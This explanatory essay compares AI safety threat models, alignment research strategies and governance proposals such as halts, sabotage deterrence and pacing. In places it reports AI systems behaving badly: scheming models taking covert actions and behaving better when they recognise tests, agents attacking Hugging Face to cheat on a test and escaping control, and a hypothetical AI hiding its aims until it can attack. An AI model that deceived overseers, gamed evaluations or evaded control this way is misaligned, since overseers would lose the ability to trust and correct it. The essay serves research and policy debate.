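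Christiano and colleagues then considered having a person operate the vault and try to trick other people. The operator knows what happened and can grade the reporter's answers accordingly, so a reporter that copied an ordinary observer would fail. One that reasoned like an exceptionally thorough observer would still pass, but it would miss tampering based on physics that nobody understands. Next they supposed that AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics. But training might give the vault's AI this knowledge far more efficiently than any scientific process could give it to people, so the reporter's answers could again be limited to what people understand.

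*Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to propose methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and acknowledged that the situations in which known methods failed might not come up in practice. One idea was to reward the reporter, a model trained to answer questions about what another model knows, for giving more varied answers, because honest answers differ between a real diamond and a convincing fake on video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that chooses at random among the possibilities consistent with the video, which makes its answers varied but not honest.

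The ARC researchers chose this strict standard because they feared, like many people who expect a sudden takeover, that a method suited to human-level AI might soon fail and leave no time to develop another. They also hoped that working on simple imagined cases would be faster than waiting for experiments.

### Do the reasons hold if the AI is probably benign?

Shlegeris lists six reasons for worst-case thinking, and two of them are weaker if a researcher thinks an AI is 95% likely to be benign. One is that an adversary will look for whatever flaw exists, but this researcher has to prepare for an adversary only as insurance against the other 5%. The other is that most of the models training could produce may be bad, which the researcher has already rejected by thinking that the AI is probably benign.

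Most of the other reasons for assuming the worst case still hold. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a method that is private under this assumption is also private under easier conditions. A comment on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much simpler to think about than a realistic one.

The same work can also achieve more in a bad scenario. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. If p is the chance of success, a small amount of progress raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work achieves about 25 times as much in the middle. Optimists therefore have a reason to work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, and people who think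 catastrophe is more likely than not have a reason to work on better ones. Researchers still need to allow for how likely each scenario is, because work that achieves 25 times as much in a scenario 50 times less likely has half the expected benefit.

Small dangers can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the group of people who label training data, but guesses that there may be 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had an independent 0.5% chance, there would be a 39% chance of at least one happening. Many of these dangers don't require a hostile AI. Ryan Greenblatt suggested another reason to consider the worst case that doesn't require one either, the planning fallacy, which is people's general tendency to be too optimistic about their plans.

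Mary Phuong proposed distinguishing the belief that things will go badly from the decision to focus on the possibility that they will. A researcher who mostly rejects that belief, because they think AI is probably benign, can still have good reasons to focus on bad outcomes.

### The case for the typical case

Researchers can study typical failures in existing systems, for example by measuring how often a model deceives its users, trying a remedy, and measuring again. If the remedy works, it helps those users immediately. The worst-case method has much weaker feedback, since its main check is whether people can imagine a failure. But tests show only the failures that somebody notices, which was Wentworth's objection to trial and error.

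A worst-case standard may also reject methods that would have worked. ARC rejected its simplest method for training an honest reporter because it could fail, without establishing how often it would. If that method would work 70% of the time and another only 1%, both would fail the worst-case test, but a developer who had to use one of them would need to know which was better. This is a serious weakness if nobody finds a perfect method in time.

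Christiano accepted much of this. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel. Even if he found a good method on paper, he expected practical work on it to require orders of magnitude more investment than the theory.

The typical case needs a definition too. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that typical-case researchers look hard for ways a method could fail and are satisfied if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. A method with a 40% chance of catastrophe would pass this test, so the standard is much too weak when the stakes are high. In response to the reader's broader scheme, Christiano said that researchers can require failures to be more or less plausible, along a spectrum, and don't need to draw a firm line.

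Another reader observed that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet real bridges usually stand. The designs people choose may therefore differ from the typical possible design. A sceptic replied that engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, whereas nobody yet knows how to design powerful AI that is safe. The comparison is less reassuring the more a new system differs from those developers have already built and used.

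### Which assumption fits current models?

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training models not to scheme. After the training, models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users, but they sometimes recognised that they were being tested. Covert actions could have fallen because the models had lost the tendency to deceive, or because they behaved well only when they expected a test. The result is encouraging about typical behaviour but is much weaker evidence about a model that is trying to pass the test.

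*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. It asked each model whether a transcript came from a test or from ordinary use, drawing on 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would in effect pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

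This experiment measured how well models recognise tests when researchers ask them directly. It didn't measure how often models think about being tested while they work, or whether they change their behaviour as a result. Other evidence suggests that some models do change their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with test recognition changed how models behaved on safety tests. A model that recognises a test may look safer than it is, but it may also misbehave because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. In either case, the test is a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

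Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, while one whose answers differ between attempts has variance. The researchers defined incoherence as variance divided by total error (bias² plus variance), so a bias² of 4 and a variance of 6 give an incoherence of 60%. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on tasks that included science, programming and safety questions.

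The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo one attempt and make another.

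Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. They recommended relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals, and less on constraining a perfect optimiser. Their emphasis on reward hacking looks sensible after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on a test. But those agents pursued the same aim through many steps, so long tasks don't always end in random failure.

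Critics thought the conclusion went too far. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM pointed out that a model that almost never errs counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are inconsistent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. He also objected that the paper largely assumes away deceptive models. A scheming model that answers every test question correctly would add nothing to bias or variance. In a reply, the paper's side agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

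The finding about long tasks is therefore useful evidence about accidents, but it provides little evidence about whether a capable AI is hiding its aims. The researchers did this work in summer 2025, and newer models may fail differently.

### When each assumption is the better guide

Researchers should assume an adversary when an AI could gain by hiding its aims and is capable enough to find flaws its overseers have missed. Good test results are a weak reason to relax this assumption if the AI can recognise the tests. If the AI is not capable enough to exploit the flaws, or if researchers have good evidence about its aims beyond its behaviour in tests, they can focus more on ordinary mistakes.

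When the risk is that training produces a bad model by chance, the frequency of bad models is usually a better guide than the worst model anyone can imagine, provided that developers can estimate it. Even a small risk may be too large if one bad model could cause a catastrophe, or if many developers each take the same risk. When nobody can estimate the frequency, as with systems very different from existing ones, it is worth accepting greater drawbacks for a method that doesn't depend on luck.

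Average performance is the right standard when people can notice and reverse errors, and worst-case performance is the right standard otherwise. A company could reasonably judge its customer service model by its average error rate and still assume the worst case for a model that helps train its successor.

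## Which governance proposals rest on which threat models?

Each of the main governance proposals addresses a particular failure and can be useless or harmful if the real danger is a different failure.

| Proposal | Threat model | Failure it blocks | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt with limits on computing power | Sudden takeover | Somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can align | Developers can hide their computing power or come to need very little |
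| Threatened sabotage of rival projects | One state gains a decisive strategic advantage or loses control of its AI | A state races ahead alone | Rivals notice the project too late or can't stop it |
| Single national project | A hostile state or careless company builds superintelligence first | Spies steal models, and domestic companies race each other | The project can't align its AI before its lead runs out |
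| Liability and identification of AI agents | Many competing systems | Owners leave others to pay for the harm their agents do | Nobody can trace the harm to one owner, or it is too large to compensate |
| Taxes on AI and required human decisions | Gradual disempowerment | Citizens lose their income and their say | The state no longer answers to citizens, or officials approve whatever AI recommends |
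| Resilience | None of the four accounts, because AI is a normal technology | Ordinary accidents and misuse do lasting damage | One failure is too fast or too large to recover from |
| Pacing | Continuous progress that AI itself speeds up | AI's abilities improve faster than safety measures | Developers waste the extra time, or the worst failures stay hidden |

### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

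*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Light-Touch", companies keep developing AI with little government control. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In "Threat of Sabotage", states slow each other down by attacking rival projects or threatening to. In "Off Switch and Halt", states first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and later agree to stop it.

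Barnett and Scher consider four dangers: loss of control, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime becomes impossible to remove. They argue that light regulation would leave governments poorly placed to prevent misuse or loss of control. A national project could secure its models better, but it would have to rush its safety work, rivals might attack it, and its leaders would gain enormous power if it succeeded. Sabotaging AI projects might slow development but could escalate into war. They prefer a halt to AI development because they think the other options all carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

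Their ranking depends heavily on the belief that nobody will learn to align superintelligence in time. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy would worry more about the benefits lost to a halt and the power of whoever enforces it. The off switch is easier to defend than the halt, since governments can build it without deciding whether they will ever use it.

### A halt with verified limits

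Scher, Barnett and two colleagues then drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². People could keep using safe existing AI systems. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the proposed limit.

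Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a hidden cluster of that size would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Better training methods would weaken this protection. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after four years a training run at the limit would achieve what takes 81 times as much computing power today. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because chip factories are few and conspicuous, while a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper. Scher and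 his colleagues admit that new methods could make the agreement less effective and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

People who expect continuous progress with visible failures hope to learn from the failures of slightly stronger systems. For them, a halt also has the drawback of keeping developers from building those systems. This drawback largely disappears under MIRI's threat model.

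### Sabotage and the national project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state racing to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it could either dominate them or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

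A rival could first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this ladder of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities. Their strategy combines deterrence with measures to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and with investment in a country's own chips and AI.

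Deterrence of this kind works only for takeoffs of a certain length. If the takeoff lasts a few days, spies won't notice it in time. If it is so gradual that nobody can gain a decisive advantage, few states will risk a war to stop it. Even for takeoffs between these extremes, the comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that is hard to mistake, whereas a state that wants to prevent superintelligence must strike first, based on intelligence about what a data centre is computing. A mistaken report could start a conflict, and the threat of sabotage gives every developer a reason to hide its work.

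Supporters of a single national project start from the same belief in a decisive advantage, but they want to win it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Supporters hope that one well-guarded project would keep its lead and could use some of that time for safety work. For example, a project with a 12-month lead could take the 9 extra months it needs to align its AI and still be ahead. If spies cut that lead to 6 months, the project would have to choose between losing the race and using an AI it can't trust. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the idea because rivals would notice such a large project and react.

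### Liability, identification, taxes and human decisions

Neither sabotage nor a national project does much to reduce harm from competition among thousands of AI systems. Governments could instead make owners liable for harm their agents cause, and require each agent to carry an identifier so that victims know whom to sue. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) describes how such identifiers might work.

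A company can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or kills the claimants. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore proposes that courts charge extra for near misses. If an AI does $1 million of damage in an accident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the court would add $100 million to the bill, the expected cost of the larger disaster. This gives companies a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for, but courts would need to estimate probabilities on which experts differ by a factor of ten or more.

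Liability works best when one owner's agent harms an identifiable victim, but people who fear competition among AI systems also expect other kinds of harm. Agents that have escaped their owner's control are the least likely to carry a valid identifier. Hugging Face contained the attack in July 2026 without knowing whose agents were responsible. In Critch's Production Web, hundreds of companies each do a little of the damage while giving their customers what they ordered, so a court might find no one at fault.

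In the gradual disempowerment account, taxes on AI pay for redistribution and keep human workers competitive for longer. Keeping workers competitive becomes harder as AI gets cheaper. If a worker costs $60,000 a year and an AI does the same job for $20,000, a 200% tax makes them equally expensive. When the AI's cost falls to $10,000, the tax has to rise to 500%. Any country that refuses to impose the tax can undercut the others.

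A law that requires human decisions depends on the human actually judging each case. An official who must approve 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies ask of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Because an official's approval alone shows very little, governments would need to check how often officials overrule the AI and whether they are right to.

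### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premises behind most of these proposals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work, which is much slower. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at least as slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, outside researchers found that a widely sold hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed about two-thirds of cases.

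Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. An AI can be better than people at many tasks without controlling money, weapons or infrastructure. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. Companies already have ways to limit machines they don't fully trust, such as giving each system only the access it needs and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They think an AI would have to prove reliable in less important roles before anybody gave it control of something vital.

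"AI as Normal Technology" expects accidents, misuse, arms races, and social harms such as inequality and concentrated power. It would place most defenses against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can scan for scams and a bank can question a suspicious payment. The paper's main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from damage, whatever its source. That includes reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, funding research on risks, and giving defenders good AI tools.

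Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, non-proliferation, which restricts who may build or obtain powerful AI, would make the world more dangerous. Licences and bans on openly released models would leave a few companies in control of powerful AI, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect thousands of products. Fewer outside researchers could look for such flaws, and the companies would gain political power. A society that relied on keeping a model scarce would also be unprepared when somebody leaked or copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see little hope of a compromise between their view and the superintelligence view, because the strict controls that suit a superintelligence would weaken the resilience they want.

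The strongest reply is that AI doesn't have to spread through the economy to become dangerous. Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a version of this argument in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Hospitals may take decades to adopt AI, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready. Some evidence now supports this. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounted for much of the increase.

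Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster progress on well-specified tasks falls far short of power over the world, and that Hugging Face's defenders contained the July attack. But those agents attacked from inside a test, before anyone had trusted them with anything important. Slow adoption by customers would not have prevented the attack, so the case for AI as a normal technology now depends more on good security inside AI companies than on how quickly everyone else adopts their products.

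### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Their aim was an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

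The letter's main premise, expressed in the words "automated AI development", is that AI could speed up its own improvement until people can't keep up. People who fear a sudden takeover and people who expect visible failures could both sign the letter, because its central request doesn't depend on what would then go wrong. Like Barnett and Scher's off switch, the request is for the ability to slow down before anyone agrees to do so. OpenAI supported the effort but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", according to its statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

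The signatories turned to government partly because companies face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had suggested that a company set itself a speed limit, with an exception if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is reasonable for each company, but if every company considers its rivals less cautious, none of them slows down.

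Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress now. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and what he thought was a sharp speedup in progress since about the summer, caused by recursive self-improvement. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This warning depends on agents becoming much more capable while remaining about as misaligned as those in the July incident. The incident is good evidence of the misalignment, but the timeline is Amodei's own guess about how soon agents will be capable enough.

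His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

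Amodei expects both the speed of the sudden takeover account and the visible failures of the continuous one. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He considers current models a "gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This argument supports iterative alignment with more time between iterations, but it is much weaker if the most dangerous models hide their aims.

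Amodei also wants democracies to stay well ahead of China, and supports tighter controls on chip exports to give them time to be careful. In November he said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if China didn't slow down too. The third step therefore matters most if pacing has to last, but TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* notes that Amodei considered a global pause agreement "unlikely".

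In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubted that the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Anyone worried mainly about power concentration has a further reason to object, because a plan to keep a few companies ahead of everyone else also protects those companies' position.

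### What had happened by December 2026

Companies have made the most progress on the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, and in October Anthropic let in six METR employees. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, these employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

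These limits mattered in METR's first report under the arrangement, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Information that shows how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals move faster, so the same conflict will probably arise at other companies.

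The second step remains mostly a proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on models that are too capable for their safeguards. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). This would give people time to examine each model first.

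Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. It also postponed the initial training of its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It assigned dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year had followed failures in its own systems. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one. The blog adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October and kept releasing products. The delay is probably real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when to end it.

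Critics of the November plan object to it for different reasons. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI, who thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so dangerous models could receive official approval. Longer waiting periods would address Yoon's objection but not theirs. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them, because the only federal bill it had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

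No country had agreed to anything like the halt MIRI proposed. The closest American proposal was a bill introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. The White House had also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent an attack made by mistake, which is a major risk of deterrence by sabotage, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

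## Which disputes in AI safety come from different threat models?

People in AI safety have argued for years over whether to stop building more capable AI, whether safety researchers should work at the companies that build it, and whether current alignment results count as progress. Different threat models explain much of the first dispute. The second depends more on how far people trust AI companies, and the third on what they accept as evidence. One way to check whether a dispute comes from different threat models is to ask whether both sides would recommend the same thing if they shared one.

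### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff speed

In an online discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) tried to find out why they disagreed about takeoff speed. Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly powerful one, but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces 0.999 new ones on average, about 0.005% of the original number remain after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold within a month or even an hour.

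He also expected behaviour to change abruptly. An AI that can hide only 95% of what its actions mean has a reason to avoid doing anything suspicious until it is certain it can hide everything, at which point it has a reason to attack.

Christiano expected AI's usefulness to grow smoothly in each field until it made AI research as a whole twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long, the six-month doubling and all later ones would fit into a year. So Christiano also expected a very fast period, but he thought people would see it coming.

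Yudkowsky doubted that advance warning would help much. Rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic once they had enough doses for themselves, and he expected governments to respond to AI just as inadequately. This is a judgement about institutions, so someone could agree with it and still accept everything Christiano said about takeoff.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had great trouble finding a prediction that would show who was right before it was too late to matter. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave less than an 8% chance that an AI could win a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that both companies' systems reached that level in July 2025.

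Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky's view about 67% of the weight. Christiano had proposed this calculation himself, but later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that a smaller change would be reasonable. Success in a mathematics contest is also weak evidence about whether one AI could suddenly take over.

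### Should developers stop or continue?

Ajeya Cotra argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence that takeoff speed is still central to disagreements about AI risk. She asks how many years' worth of technological progress at the old human pace the world would make each year once AI had automated scientists' intellectual work. If the answer is a hundred, a country with a six-month lead in AI could have weapons decades ahead of its rivals'. Slowing down would then give people a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with the technology of 2200. If AI speeds up science only modestly, there is much less reason to slow down. Cotra adds that many people who aren't worried about AI risk now also expect AGI within a few years, so people can agree about when it will arrive without realizing that they disagree about what happens next.

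Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, traced several of his disagreements with MIRI to takeoff speed when he replied to *The Problem*, MIRI's case for a halt. He and MIRI want different things from governments and disagree about how to ask for them and whether companies can reduce the risk much by themselves. He also disagrees with Yudkowsky's view, as he understands it, that humanity would fail even if it had a ten-year pause in which researchers could use AGI to work on aligning superintelligence.

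A pause that long would remove the problem of speed, so this last disagreement is really about how difficult alignment is. Another participant thought Yudkowsky would see better odds with such a pause but would still bet on failure. One reason was that alignment may need a kind of philosophical work that companies aren't attempting and that AI can't easily do for them. Speed and difficulty together suggest different policies:

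| | Ten years of work with advanced AI would probably solve alignment | Ten years would probably not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Halt before the takeoff and use the time to solve alignment | Halt indefinitely |
| **Continuous takeoff** | Continue slowly and pause when failures outpace repairs | Halt indefinitely, with more time to arrange it |

If Yudkowsky and Shlegeris agreed on which of these four cases was real, they would probably recommend similar policies. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for the United States and China to verify each other's slowdown while companies in several countries develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This plan makes sense if a decade would be enough, but on Yudkowsky's view it would mostly delay the catastrophe.

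People with the same threat model can still disagree about what to campaign for. One participant in the exchange thought it about 60% likely that alignment requires difficult philosophical work that takes many years, and argued that even a 15% chance would make an indefinite pause "basically necessary". Shlegeris replied that a policy can be right for humanity without being the best use of one person's effort, because that person might do more good by working on the other 85% of cases. To take invented numbers, suppose governments have a 10% chance of agreeing to a ten-year pause and a 1% chance of agreeing to an indefinite one. If ten years is enough in 85% of cases, a campaign for the shorter pause has an 8.5% chance of preventing the catastrophe, compared with at most 1% for the longer one. The choice of campaign therefore also depends on political forecasts.

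Disputes can also come from different values. Another participant thought it would be natural to take a thousand years for careful research when the entire future is at stake. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today could accept the same estimate of the danger and still reject such a long delay, because none of those people would live to benefit.

### Should safety researchers work at leading laboratories?

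Shlegeris thinks people can change how companies behave enough to reduce the risk substantially, without much help from governments. One way is to have a few safety-minded staff, perhaps ten, at each laboratory. His critic replied that nearly all companies would have to become extremely cautious, and that company cultures are hard to change. Even if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all changed, another company could still be reckless.

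If both sides expected continuous progress with visible failures, they would probably want many safety researchers inside the companies. Employees can study models that outsiders never see, such as the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. If both expected a sudden takeover but thought alignment could be solved in time, a few jobs at the leading project would matter more than anything else in the field. If they thought it could not, both would tell researchers to leave and argue for a halt. People who expect harm from competition among many systems would send more researchers to regulators and standards bodies, because no company controls how its competitors' systems behave.

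Much of the dispute would remain after this agreement, because it depends on whether managers listen. Suppose a researcher's advice would remove four units of risk if the company followed it, but the researcher's presence adds one unit by making the company faster and more respectable. Taking the job then reduces risk only if managers are more than 25% likely to follow the advice. Two researchers with identical threat models could put that chance at 10% and 50%, and both could cite events from 2026 as evidence. OpenAI accepted expensive pauses after its agents escaped, but in June its on-call staff had advised that the run could continue. Employees should be especially careful with their own estimates, since their salaries and shares give them a reason to overrate their influence.

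### Do current alignment results count as progress?

When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, the models took fewer covert actions but sometimes recognised that researchers were testing them. Someone who expects continuous progress can see this as an imperfect method that the next round of work can improve. In 2021, Yudkowsky described a worse possibility, in which an early AI that partly understands its situation avoids whatever its operators would notice and dislike, and they congratulate themselves on having built a good AI. Covert actions would fall in either case, so the drop doesn't show which view is right.

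Jan Kulveit attributes part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how sharply weak and strong AI systems differ. He describes Yudkowsky as imagining a sharp boundary between weak systems, which are safe but can't help with alignment, and strong ones, which could help but will kill people by default. Kulveit thinks the differences are mostly gradual. If he is right, a result on one model should partly carry over to the next.

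If both sides expected gradual change, they would count a method as progress when it worked on several successive models. If it prevented 90% of deception in one model, 80% in the next and 50% in the one after, they would consider it useful but treat the decline as a warning. If both expected a jump, they would give these results little weight without a reason to think the method would still work after the jump, such as a proof or a detailed understanding of how the model works.

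They could still disagree about how good that reason had to be. Some researchers trust a careful argument about systems nobody has built, while others want a measurement. The same difference appeared when forecasters and AI experts spent eight weeks trying to resolve their disagreement about extinction.

### An experiment in changing minds

The experiment ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued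 with each other online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, before the project | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, after the project | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
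| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being | 40% | 30% |

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the small movement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how soon it would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The first three are parts of a threat model, and the fourth is largely about trust in institutions.

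The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, while a no would reassure the worried group. Yet the institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. Economic growth and most measures of AI ability were weaker questions. The worried group cared most about results in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so evidence that changed one group's views would often not change the other's.

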